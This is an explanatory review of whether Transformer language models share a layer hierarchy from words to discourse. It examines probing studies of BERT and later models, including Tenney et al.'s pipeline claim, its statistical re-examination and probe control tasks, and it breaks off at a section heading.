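# Do Transformer Language Models Share a Layer Hierarchy from Words to Discourse?

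## What does the claim of a universal layer hierarchy say?

A Transformer language model is a neural network that turns text into vectors, passes them through a stack of similarly built layers, and uses the result to predict words. Since 2019 many researchers have described that stack as a hierarchy in which early layers handle words and syntax, middle layers handle meaning, and late layers handle discourse (the links between clauses and sentences). The best-known source is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), in which Tenney, Das and Pavlick studied BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Researchers now make the same claim about models with different designs, different training and several times as many layers.

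### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This input embedding is layer 0. Every later layer is one Transformer block with two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. For each token, attention computes how much weight to give the other tokens, then copies in a weighted mix of information from them. The feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The smaller version of BERT has 12 of these blocks, and Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80.

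A layer does not replace its input. It adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so that after layer ℓ the vector for a token is

h_ℓ = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_ℓ

where h_0 is the input embedding and u_i is whatever layer i added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

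BERT is an encoder, which uses the context on both sides of each token and is trained to fill in hidden tokens. GPT-2 and Llama are decoders, which use only earlier tokens to predict the next one. Most of the early evidence for the hierarchy came from encoders, but people now apply it mostly to decoders.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a linguistic property from a model's activations. To find out whether layer 5 holds information about tense, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, saves the layer-5 vector of each verb, and trains a logistic regression to predict "past" or "present" from that vector alone. She then tests it on held-out verbs. High accuracy means that the information is there in a form the probe can extract. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, and the layer with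 the highest accuracy is the peak layer. The procedure doesn't change the language model, so it cannot show whether later layers use the tense information.

In an intervention, researchers change the model or its activations and measure the effect on later layers or on the output. They might delete a layer, add noise to its weights, replace a token's vector with one from another sentence, or add a chosen vector to the residual stream (called steering). If erasing tense information at layer 5 makes the model produce wrong verb forms, the model was using that information.

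Both methods require choosing a token as well as a layer. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) reports an experiment that probed for sentence type in Greek sentences with relative clauses. On activations from before the clause, the probe stayed at chance at every layer, because the text had not yet revealed the sentence type. On activations from after the clause, it beat chance from the early layers onward, did best in the middle layers and fell back towards chance in the final ones.

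### The linguistic levels and the classical pipeline

The hierarchy claim sorts linguistic information into ordered levels. The sentence "The nurse thanked Maria because she had stayed late" can illustrate all of them.

| Level | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Word identity | "thanked" is a form of the verb "thank" |
| Morphological | Inflection | "thanked" is past tense; "nurse" is singular |
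| Syntactic | Parts of speech and sentence structure | "The nurse" is the subject of "thanked", "Maria" its object |
| Semantic | Types of entity; who did what to whom | Maria is a person; the nurse gives the thanks and Maria receives them |
| Discourse | Links across clauses and sentences | "she" refers to Maria; the second clause gives the reason for the first |

Syntactic and semantic roles often coincide, but not always. In "Maria was thanked by the nurse", Maria is the grammatical subject, but the nurse does the thanking. Coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Maria" and "she", is hard to assign to one level. It can hold within a single clause, and some researchers classify it as semantics and others as discourse. If coreference is the only evidence that discourse comes last, the conclusion depends on that classification.

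Information at one level can also help resolve ambiguity at another. Grammar allows "she" to be either woman, but a reader chooses Maria because staying late is a reason to thank someone. If the second clause were "although she was in a hurry", the nurse would be the more likely choice. At the token "she", an encoder model can use the rest of the clause as a clue, but a decoder model can use only the tokens up to that point.

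Before neural networks became dominant, engineers usually built language-processing systems as a chain of separate programs. A tagger labelled "thanked" as a verb. A parser used the tags to build a sentence tree, and an entity recogniser marked "Maria" as a person. A role labeller then used the tree to work out who thanked whom, and a coreference resolver linked "she" to "Maria". Each program took earlier output as its input, so a tagging error could cause errors in every later step. Tenney and colleagues' title refers to this classical pipeline, and they found that its steps appeared in BERT in roughly the same order. Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined that evidence in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and judged it inconclusive. The comparison with a pipeline also implies that later stages depend on earlier ones, which a sequence of probe results does not establish.

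### Decoding order and causal order

Decoding order ranks linguistic properties by the layer at which probes read them out best. The hierarchy claim predicts that probe performance peaks earliest for lexical information, followed by morphology, syntax, semantics and finally discourse. A different order would refute the claim if the differences between peaks were larger than the variation between datasets and training runs. Performance curves too flat to have a meaningful peak would also refute it.

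Probing curves are sometimes flat across layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) probed 25 models, from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B, for word identity and inflection in six languages. Word identity was prominent in early layers and weakened with depth, largely as the hierarchy predicts. Inflection was linearly decodable throughout the model, so it is hard to assign to any one region.

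People who cite the hierarchy also do not all mean the same one. Some versions place syntax in the early layers. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) instead assigns layers 1 to 5 of 12-layer BERT to surface features such as parts of speech, and layers 6 to 9 to syntax and local meaning. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of work on syntactic knowledge in language models, found that studies most often locate syntax in the middle layers, but typically describe its encoding there as stronger rather than exclusive. The review also notes that the line between "middle" and "upper" is somewhat subjective and varies between studies. Claims about "early" or "middle" layers are therefore hard to refute unless they specify layer numbers.

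Causal order is the order, by depth, in which the model computes or uses the properties. If a model computes semantic roles from syntax, then erasing syntactic information at the layers that supposedly compute it should damage role information in later layers. The claim fails if the role information survives intact, or if the model uses the supposedly later property at a shallower depth than the earlier one. A null result needs careful interpretation, because a model may keep several copies of the same information, and later layers may repair the damage.

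The two orders can differ. A probe may find a property at a layer where the model doesn't use it, or the model may use a property at a layer where it is stored in a form that a linear probe misses. Li and Subramani report a case of the first kind. In models that strongly compress their representations in the middle layers, steering at those layers worked less well even though probe accuracy there remained high, so probe accuracy alone would not have shown that those layers were worse for steering.

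### What "universal" could mean

Universality is a further claim that can be made about either order. The weakest common version is that information in models shifts roughly from local to global as depth increases. A stricter version is that the levels come in the same order in every model. An even stricter version is that each level sits at the same relative depth (the layer number divided by the total number of layers) in every model.

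Two models can have the same ranking without having the same relative depths. Suppose, as an invented example, that probes in a 32-layer model peak at layer 8 for syntax, layer 16 for semantic roles and layer 24 for coreference. An 80-layer model with peaks at layers 20, 40 and 60 has the same ranking and the same relative depths (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75). If its peaks were instead at layers 8, 16 and 24, the ranking would be the same, but the relative depths would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A researcher who looked for coreference at 75% depth would then be 36 layers too high.

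*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) compared a Dutch BERT with multilingual BERT, using probes for four tasks on six datasets. The two models belong to the same family and both roughly followed the classical order, but the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model.

Different observations would also refute each version. One model in which two levels reliably swap places refutes the same-ranking claim if "every model" is meant literally, but testing a claim about most models requires counting the exceptions. The claim of shared relative depth is false if the fractions differ between models by more than measurement error, even if the ranking holds. Refuting the local-to-global trend would require models in which properties that depend on distant words are readable at the same depth as properties of single words, or at a shallower one.

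That last observation is unlikely, for a reason that has little to do with linguistics. At layer 0, a token's vector contains no information about the other tokens, so in any Transformer, word identity is available before anything that depends on context, whatever the later layers do. Evidence for the weak trend is therefore easy to find, and it gives little support to the stricter versions.

### Why stacked layers need not mean stacked levels

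The stack fixes an order of computation, so layer 10 cannot use what layer 11 produces. But the architecture does not require an order of linguistic levels, in which each layer handles a slightly wider stretch of text or a slightly more abstract property than the one below.

In every layer of a standard Transformer, a token can draw on any token it is allowed to see, however distant, so the attention window does not gradually widen with depth. Elhage and colleagues showed that models with one attention layer and no feed-forward networks already learn patterns that link a distant earlier token to the current one and to the next. Some mechanisms do need more depth. The attention heads they call induction heads, which account for some of a small model's ability to learn from its context, develop only in models with at least two attention layers. This requirement still allows many possible arrangements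 in a model with 32 or 80 layers.

The residual stream makes the order even less strict. Because every layer adds to the same sum, a late layer can read directly what the first layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues describe such connections with "virtual weights", the product of the matrix by which one layer writes to the stream and the matrix by which a later layer reads from it. This product measures how strongly the two layers connect, however far apart they are. Layers can also store information in separate subspaces, which are separate sets of directions within the same vector. One layer could therefore add syntactic information in one subspace and semantic information in another, and layer 30 could read the identity of a word that has been in the stream since layer 0.

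Probe curves are also hard to interpret because information stays in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it, so a property may remain readable long after the model last uses it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information, perhaps to free up space. A curve might therefore fall because information is being deleted rather than because the model is moving from one linguistic level to the next.

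The best argument for expecting an order anyway is that the levels depend on each other. For example, it is hard to know who thanked whom without knowing which noun is the subject. But a model need not always identify the subject first. In most English sentences like "The nurse thanked Maria", word order alone shows who did what to whom, so a model could assign the roles without anything like a parse. Harder sentences might require one. An average over thousands of sentences could then show a tidy sequence that few individual sentences follow. Whether trained models settle into an order is an empirical question.

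### The hierarchy as a premise

Researchers now use the hierarchy to choose layers and interpret results. Two papers from 2026 show what the hierarchy contributes and how much of their evidence depends on it.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, tried to correct a small "student" model's answers with vectors from a separately trained "teacher", usually a larger one. They ran the same questions through both models and fitted a linear map W from the teacher's vectors to the student's. On questions that the teacher got right and the student got wrong, they blended the translated vector into the student's residual stream:

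h_final = (1 − α) h_student + α W h_teacher

The models differ in depth, so the intervention method needs a rule for pairing their layers. It pairs them by relative depth, on the ground that a layer at 75% depth in a 32-layer model has "an analogous functional role" to one at 75% depth in an 80-layer model. This matches layer 24 with layer 60. The paper cites two sources for the hierarchy behind this rule: Tenney and colleagues, whose evidence came from BERT models of 12 and 24 layers, and a 2022 review of probing methods by Yonatan Belinkov.

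Most of Armstrong and colleagues' experiments depend on this premise less than the wording suggests. For each of 20 teacher–student pairs, they tried all 16 combinations of teacher and student depths, using four relative depths (25%, 50%, 75% and 90%), and reported the best correction rate, which averaged about 25% on each of two benchmarks. They had hypothesised that injection would work best at around 75% of the student's depth. In the pair they discuss most fully, the correction rate rose steadily with the depth of the teacher's layer, but the student's layer had a weaker and less consistent effect, with equally good results at 75% and 90%. These results don't particularly support a shared functional stage at 75%. The premise matters more in their test of whether a map fitted on factual questions also works for arithmetic, because they fixed both models at 75% depth for all 20 pairs and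 checked the other combinations in only one pair.

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, rely on the hierarchy to say what a layer does. They studied LLaVA 1.6, which takes both images and text and uses a 40-layer decoder for language. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time, had the damaged model name the 175 pictures of a clinical test, and compared its errors with those of 88 people who had aphasia, a language impairment, after a stroke. They checked whether the pictures that were hard for the patients were also hard for the model. For correct naming, the match was closest when they added noise to layer 22, at 55% depth.

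Yang and colleagues call layer 22 a semantic processing layer, largely on the basis of probing studies from 2019 and 2020. Those studies examined BERT and other text-only models of the time, which had fewer layers and, in BERT's case, a different training objective. The paper's measurements fit the label only in part. Semantic errors, such as "dog" for "cat", matched the patients' best when the damage was at layer 35, nearly 90% of the way up, which the team attributes to competition between words at the output. Damage at layer 22 did best reproduce the patients' pattern of difficulty in correct naming, but correct naming also depends on recognising the picture, and some of the worst mismatches between model and patients were pictures that the model had misidentified visually. The paper's central result does not depend on the label. Six of eight response categories matched the patients' pattern,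 while the two that depend on the sounds of words did not.

Other papers use the same reasoning on a smaller scale. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* selects BERT's layer 8 for analysis because earlier work placed the transition from structure to meaning there. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) finds that vectors from between 56% and 70% of total depth work best for picking out correct answers in five models of 16 to 32 layers, and interprets that band as a shift away from syntactic and shallow semantic features. The paper measured the agreement between the five models, but its account of what the layers do before the shift draws on citations of Tenney and of Belinkov.

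*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses the claim more cautiously. It cites much of the same literature for the view that layers encode different properties, then compares early, middle and late layers without preferring any of them. This takes only seven configurations in each model: three single layers, three ranges of neighbouring layers, and all layers at once. The models have 28, 36 and 64 layers, and the ranges scale to cover a similar share of each model's depth.

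## What did the BERT studies find, and did their results hold up?

The idea that different layers of a language model encode different kinds of linguistic information is older than BERT. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared four language models trained on the same billion-word benchmark of English news. They were a 2-layer and a 4-layer LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time), a 6-layer Transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. The paper reported that in every architecture, the word embeddings encoded only morphology, the lowest layers above them encoded local syntax, and the upper layers encoded longer-range relations such as coreference. The researchers likened this progression to the hierarchy of features in image-recognition networks.

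Their own illustration showed some overlap between levels. They plotted how similar the words of one sentence were to each other in the 4-layer LSTM. In the bottom layer, the words of a phrase such as "the new international space station" clustered together. In the top layer, "it" was close to "government", the noun it referred to, which hinted at coreference. But the verbs also clustered there, and the team took this as a sign of part-of-speech information, which the hierarchy places near the bottom.

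Peters and colleagues fed such a model into another system by averaging its layers, using weights that the system learned for each task. A large weight suggested that the task needed that layer. A year later, Tenney and colleagues used the same kind of weights to measure depth in BERT.

### Two measures of depth

Tenney and colleagues studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and BERT-large, which has 24. They froze both models so that training a probe could not change them, and used a method called edge probing. The probe takes the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. In "The nurse thanked Maria because she had stayed late", it might take the vectors for "thanked" and "Maria" and predict Maria's semantic role, or take those for "Maria" alone and predict that the word refers to a person. Every task has this form, so one type of classifier can serve for all of them.

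They used eight tasks. Six belong to the classical pipeline: parts of speech, constituents (phrases, such as noun phrases), dependencies (grammatical relations between words, such as subject and verb), entity types, semantic roles and coreference. The other two also concern meaning. Semantic proto-roles divide a role into properties, such as whether a participant acted deliberately. Relation classification involves identifying how two nouns are connected, for example as cause and effect.

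The first measure comes from a probe that sees all layers at once. Its input for a token is a weighted average of that token's vectors,

m = γ (s_0 h_0 + s_1 h_1 + … + s_L h_L)

where h_ℓ is the token's vector at layer ℓ, L is the number of layers, and γ is a learned scaling factor. The probe also learns the weights s_0 to s_L, which are positive and add up to 1. The centre of gravity is the average layer under those weights:

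centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s_ℓ, for ℓ from 0 to L

It indicates which layers the probe drew on when all of them were available.

For the second measure, they trained a series of probes. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. If Score_ℓ is the accuracy of the probe that sees everything up to layer ℓ (they used the F1 score), then Δ_ℓ = Score_ℓ − Score_(ℓ−1) is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, and

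expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, for ℓ from 1 to L

The sum in the denominator simplifies to Score_L − Score_0, the total improvement over a probe that uses only the input embeddings, so the expected layer describes only what context adds. In an invented example, a four-layer model has scores of 80, 86, 88, 88 and 90. The improvements are 6, 2, 0 and 2, and the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×2 + 4×2) / 10 = 1.8, although the probe that uses all four layers scores highest. The metric has stayed in use, and *Derivational Probing* (2025) restates it in a study of how syntactic structure emerges across layers.

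### The order in BERT-large

Tenney and colleagues concluded that the tasks appear in the classical order, with parts of speech lowest, followed by parsing, entity types, semantic roles and coreference. These are their values for BERT-large, rounded to one decimal place.

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Dependencies | 5.7 | 13.8 |
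| Entity types | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| Semantic relations | 9.4 | 12.8 |

The expected layer follows the pipeline closely, except that entity types come slightly before dependencies. The centre of gravity separates the tasks much less. Parts of speech have the lowest centre of gravity and coreference has the highest, but the other six tasks are within about one layer of each other.

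The measures also gave different layers. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The team argued that a probe can guess many examples from shallow statistics, so the first few layers raise the score quickly and only the harder examples need the later ones. For semantic roles, one measure gives layer 6 or 7 and the other gives layer 13 or 14, so there is no single answer to where BERT-large handles them.

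For semantic relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 would give a centre of gravity of 12, and these two tasks are at 12.8 and 12.7. A value near the middle can therefore mean that the information is in the middle layers or that it is in all of them. The expected layer has the same weakness, since equal improvements at every layer would put it at 12.5. All eight tasks are below that, so a high value, such as the 9.9 for proto-roles, may only mean that the improvements are spread out, not that anything in particular happens around layer 10. The team acknowledged that semantic information was harder to localise than syntax, and left open whether BERT represents it poorly or whether it is inherently diffuse.

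The tasks generally came in the same order in BERT-base and BERT-large, and the most important layers for each task were at roughly the same relative depth in both models. This is the closest the early work came to evidence for a shared relative depth. But Google built both models to the same design and trained them with the same objective, so the comparison can't show whether the match would hold between models that differ in more than size.

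### Sentences that depart from the order

Tenney and colleagues also tracked how the probes' predictions for individual sentences changed across layers, using five tasks with labels in the same corpus. One sentence began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "toronto" is a sports team and "smoked" means "beat easily". By layer 2 or 3, the probes identified "toronto" as the one being beaten. The entity probe first labelled it as a place and switched to an organisation only between layers 3 and 7. Entity labelling is supposed to be the lower-level task, yet the entity label changed after the semantic role was clear.

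In another of their examples, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", "china today" is the name of a broadcaster. Here the label changes did follow the order of the pipeline. The part-of-speech label for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed from a date to an organisation in layers 4 and 5. The probes did not label "china today" as the agent until layers 6 to 9.

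The team interpreted the "toronto" case as high-level information helping to correct a low-level decision. The probes show which label changed first, but not whether BERT used the role to determine the entity type, since both labels could depend on some other clue, such as "playoffs". The team stated that the order holds on average and that individual decisions often depart from it. The averages came from English text and one family of encoder models.

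### Surface, syntactic and semantic tasks

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion with simpler probes. Each probe classified a whole sentence using one layer's vector for a special token that BERT-base adds at the start. They sorted ten tasks into three groups and concluded that surface information is in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The table gives the best layer for each task and all the layers whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best.

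| Task | Group | Best layer | Layers within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 2–3 |
| Which word the sentence contains | Surface | 4 | 4–5 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 6 | 2, 5–6 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 6–9 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | Syntactic | 9 | 9–12 |
| Tense of the main verb | Semantic | 9 | 5–12 |
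| Number of the subject | Semantic | 6 | 6–10 |
| Number of the object | Semantic | 7 | 4–9 |
| Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | Semantic | 12 | 11–12 |
| Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | Semantic | 9 | 9–10 |

The surface tasks do peak at different layers from the others, but the best layers for the syntactic and semantic tasks overlap almost completely. Several curves are so flat that the best layer means little. For example, accuracy on tense is 90.0% at layer 9 and 89.5% at both layer 5 and layer 12. Only the replaced-word task peaks at the top layer, and the probe's accuracy on it never exceeds 65%.

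The grouping is also open to question, because many linguists would call tense and number morphology. Moving the three tense and number tasks out of the semantic group would leave two semantic tasks, which peak at layers 9 and 12. That fits the claim that semantics comes last. But morphology would then peak at layers 6 to 9, as late as syntax, although the hierarchy puts it before syntax.

In other results from the same paper, syntax appears across most of the model. When Jawahar and colleagues clustered the vectors of short phrases, the clusters matched phrase types best in layer 1, with a score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell to 0.16 by layer 8. They also trained a second network to approximate each layer of BERT from word embeddings and word positions. They compared several ways of describing a word's position, such as counting from the left or giving its place in the syntax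 tree. Tree positions gave the closest approximation from layer 5 through layer 12.

The paper's evidence on surface features is firmer, because the team repeated the ten tasks on a BERT with random weights. Sentence length was easy to read from the top layer of this untrained model, but accuracy at the same layer, layer 12, was 21 points lower in the trained model. The team suggested that training makes BERT store more complex information at the expense of basic features like this. So at least part of the loss of surface information in the upper layers comes from training rather than from stacking layers.

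Their last test held the linguistic level constant and varied the difficulty. The probe had to predict whether a hidden verb was singular or plural, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where "cabinet" might mislead it. With no misleading noun in between, every layer scored between 91% and 96%. With four misleading nouns, the score rose from 20% at layer 1 to 49% at layer 9. Depth therefore mattered much more for hard cases of agreement than for easy ones, though both are syntax. The harder sentences also had more distance between subject and verb, an average of 13.3 words compared with 1.5. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, later reproduced Tenney and colleagues' measurements on BERT-base but rejected the pipeline interpretation, because this kind of distance can change the order of the tasks across layers.

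### BERT models for other languages

Both 2019 papers used English. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, Wietse de Vries and two colleagues applied the mixing-weight method to BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and to multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They found roughly the classical order in both models. The weights generally peaked between layers 5 and 9 and then fell. They suggested that this happens because BERT is trained to output specific word pieces, so its last layers lose generalisations and again represent the identity of individual tokens.

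The team tentatively suggested that multilingual BERT's peaks come earlier because a vocabulary shared by so many languages forces the model to start this return sooner. Both models have 12 layers, so their peaks should have fallen at the same layers if the number of layers alone determined their position.

De Vries and colleagues then examined a single task, part-of-speech tagging. They trained one probe for each layer of each model, including layer 0, for a total of 26. Every probe was right on the same 85% of words in the test set, so any difference between layers came from the remaining 1,720. Among these, nouns were easy to identify in the early layers, while accuracy on verbs kept improving for several more layers. Accuracy on function words such as pronouns and determiners improved for about six layers and then stayed level. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify towards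 the top layers.

The BERTje probes' labels for some words went from right to wrong and back across layers. The probes mislabelled the Dutch adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, but labelled it correctly in the layers before and after. The overall peak for part-of-speech tagging doesn't show these changes, and the team advised users to combine several layers instead of picking the best one.

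Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, asked where information first appears rather than where it is most readable. They studied seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained for a different language. For every layer, they measured how much a probe gained from being given that layer and the one below it, compared with the lower one alone. About three quarters of the total gain in part-of-speech tagging came in the first three layers. The peaks in the middle of the model mostly reflected information that earlier layers had already supplied.

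They also tested two predictions about order. The first was that a model should identify a word's most common part of speech earlier than a rarer one, such as "run" as a noun. This held in all seven models when measured by peak layer, but when measured by largest gain, the rarer uses came slightly earlier on average. The second was that a word's parent in the syntax tree should be readable before its grandparent. By peak layer, this was true in three models, false in one and a tie in three. Peaks for the same task also varied widely between languages, ranging from layer 4 in Finnish to layer 11 in German for the rarer parts of speech.

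### The 2022 re-examination

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn first ran statistical tests on the published results of both 2019 papers, which had drawn their conclusions largely from inspecting tables and charts. For Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks, they used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree on every pair of items and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between a task's best layer and its group was 0.60, but it fell to 0.27 without the two surface tasks. When they forced each task into a separate layer, choosing the assignment with the best combined accuracy, the correlation was 0.46 with the surface tasks and 0.05 without them.

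Their assessment of Tenney and colleagues' result depended on the measure. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated very strongly with pipeline order (r = 0.93), but the centre of gravity did not (r = 0.32, p = 0.44). Pipeline order also correlated almost as strongly as the expected layer did with how unevenly a task's improvements were spread over the layers (r = −0.87). Tasks later in the pipeline had more evenly spread improvements, and the arithmetic above shows that an even spread is enough to raise the expected layer. Tenney and colleagues' charts support this reading, since the largest single improvement came within the first four layers in all eight tasks, and in the first layer in six of them.

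Niu and colleagues raised two further objections to the expected layer. They argued that layer numbers only rank the layers, so it makes no sense to average them. This is debatable because a layer number is also the number of blocks a vector has passed through, although nothing guarantees that each block does the same amount of processing. Their more damaging objection is that a probe's score often dropped when it was given one more layer, even though it had at least as much information as before. Tenney and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, in which a probe learns accidental patterns in its training data. The scores therefore depend on the quality of the probe as well as the contents of the layer. These drops count as negative improvements, which can also distort the average. In an extreme, invented case with improvements of 6 at layer 1, 6 at layer 2 and −2 at layer 12, the expected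 layer would be (6 + 12 − 24) / 10 = −0.6, which is below the bottom of the model.

They then built a probe of their own, GridLoc, and ran it on BERT-base with the same ten tasks. Tenney and colleagues had learned one set of layer weights per task and applied it to every sentence. GridLoc computes new weights for each sentence, over tokens as well as layers. In each layer, a small recurrent network reads the vectors of the whole sentence and gives every token a weight,

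token weights in layer ℓ = softmax(w_token · RNN(H_ℓ))

where H_ℓ is the set of token vectors in layer ℓ, w_token is a learned vector, and softmax converts scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weighted average of the token vectors gives one summary vector ĥ_ℓ for each layer. A second step weights the layers in the same way,

layer weights = softmax(w_layer · ĥ_0, w_layer · ĥ_1, …)

with the sequence running over the layers that the probe covers. A classifier predicts the property from the weighted average of the summaries. The team trained each probe from 20 random starting points (seeds) and recorded it after each of 30 passes through the training data, which gave 600 results per task.

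The layer weights were unstable. For a given task, the layer with the highest weight often changed from one sentence to the next, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the ten tasks, reaching 2.4 layers for tense. This spread also depended on the seed. On the task about swapped neighbouring words, one run had a standard deviation of 2.2 layers and a cluster of sentences at layer 12, while another had a standard deviation of 0.8 and no such cluster. The weights also changed with training time, and in one run their averages did not settle until about the fifteenth pass. Different seeds and training times changed only the probe, because BERT itself was the same model throughout. These differences therefore show that the probe is noisy, but not whether BERT has a stable layer order.

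Token positions were much more consistent. In nine of the ten tasks, the probe usually relied on the same token in every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense. It used the verb or its ending for tense, the subject noun for subject number, and the conjunction for swapped clauses. Jawahar and colleagues had read everything from the special token at the start of the sentence, so their curve for tense may partly show how many layers information from the verb takes to reach that token. But letting the probe choose its token still did not produce good evidence for the pipeline. The correlation between best layer and group was 0.50 over all 600 results per task, and 0.13 without the surface tasks.

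The exception was the depth of the syntax tree, for which GridLoc relied on different parts of speech at different layers. Prepositions received their highest weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues could not explain how this helps a probe estimate tree depth. But the classical pipeline labels all parts of speech in one step, whereas these peaks were spread over about four of BERT's 12 layers.

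The separation of surface information from everything else held up in all of these tests. The distance between the two ends of Tenney and colleagues' list also held up, though less securely. Both of their measures put parts of speech lowest and coreference well above the syntactic tasks. The order of the steps in between did not hold up. Niu and colleagues pointed out that the data fit another arrangement equally well, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run through the layers in parallel, with semantic information spread most evenly.

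## Can probes show which linguistic level comes first?

To rank linguistic levels, researchers compare layers on one task to find its depth, then compare depths across tasks. Both comparisons rely on probe scores, but Niu and colleagues found that changing a probe's random seed can change its results even when BERT stays the same. The scores also vary with probe size, the amount of training data and the label set. Since 2019, several teams have tried to separate the layer's contribution to the score from other influences.

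### Probe capacity and control tasks

High accuracy shows that a given kind of probe, with a given amount of training, can predict the labels from a layer's vectors, but not that the model worked out the property. A word's vector usually reveals which word it is, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a probe that labels "walk" as a verb just by recognising the word, with no information about its role in the sentence.

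This risk grows with the probe's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can learn. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), first passes the vector through one or more hidden layers, so it can combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag. If "walk" happened to become a preposition, then every "walk" in the data counted as a preposition. No rule of language helps with this control task, so a probe can only recognise each word and memorise its tag. They built a similar control for dependency edges, where the real task is to find the word that governs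 another. Each word's random rule was to choose itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers above its word embeddings. These results are for the first LSTM layer, in percent. The bilinear probe is the linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words.

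| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the large MLP was barely more accurate than the linear probe but far better at memorising. Shrinking it to 10 hidden units hardly reduced its part-of-speech accuracy. Choosing between the linear probe and the MLP is harder for dependency edges. The MLP was 3.3 points more accurate on that task, but the improvement could come from memorising or from syntactic information that ELMo stores in a nonlinear form.

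Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With a linear probe on ELMo, part-of-speech accuracy was higher in the first LSTM layer (97.2%) than in the second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4) than in the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it more.

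But selectivity has its own bias as a measure of depth. Between the two layers, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real task and by 6.0 on the control task, so selectivity rose entirely because word identity was lost. If word identity fades with depth in a model, selectivity will tend to rise with depth for every task whose accuracy holds steady. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That may be reasonable for a single layer, but the layer with the highest selectivity is not necessarily where the model computes the property.

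Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out that control tasks of this kind suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. The control has to match whatever shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B beat the shuffled control.

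### Measuring effort in bits

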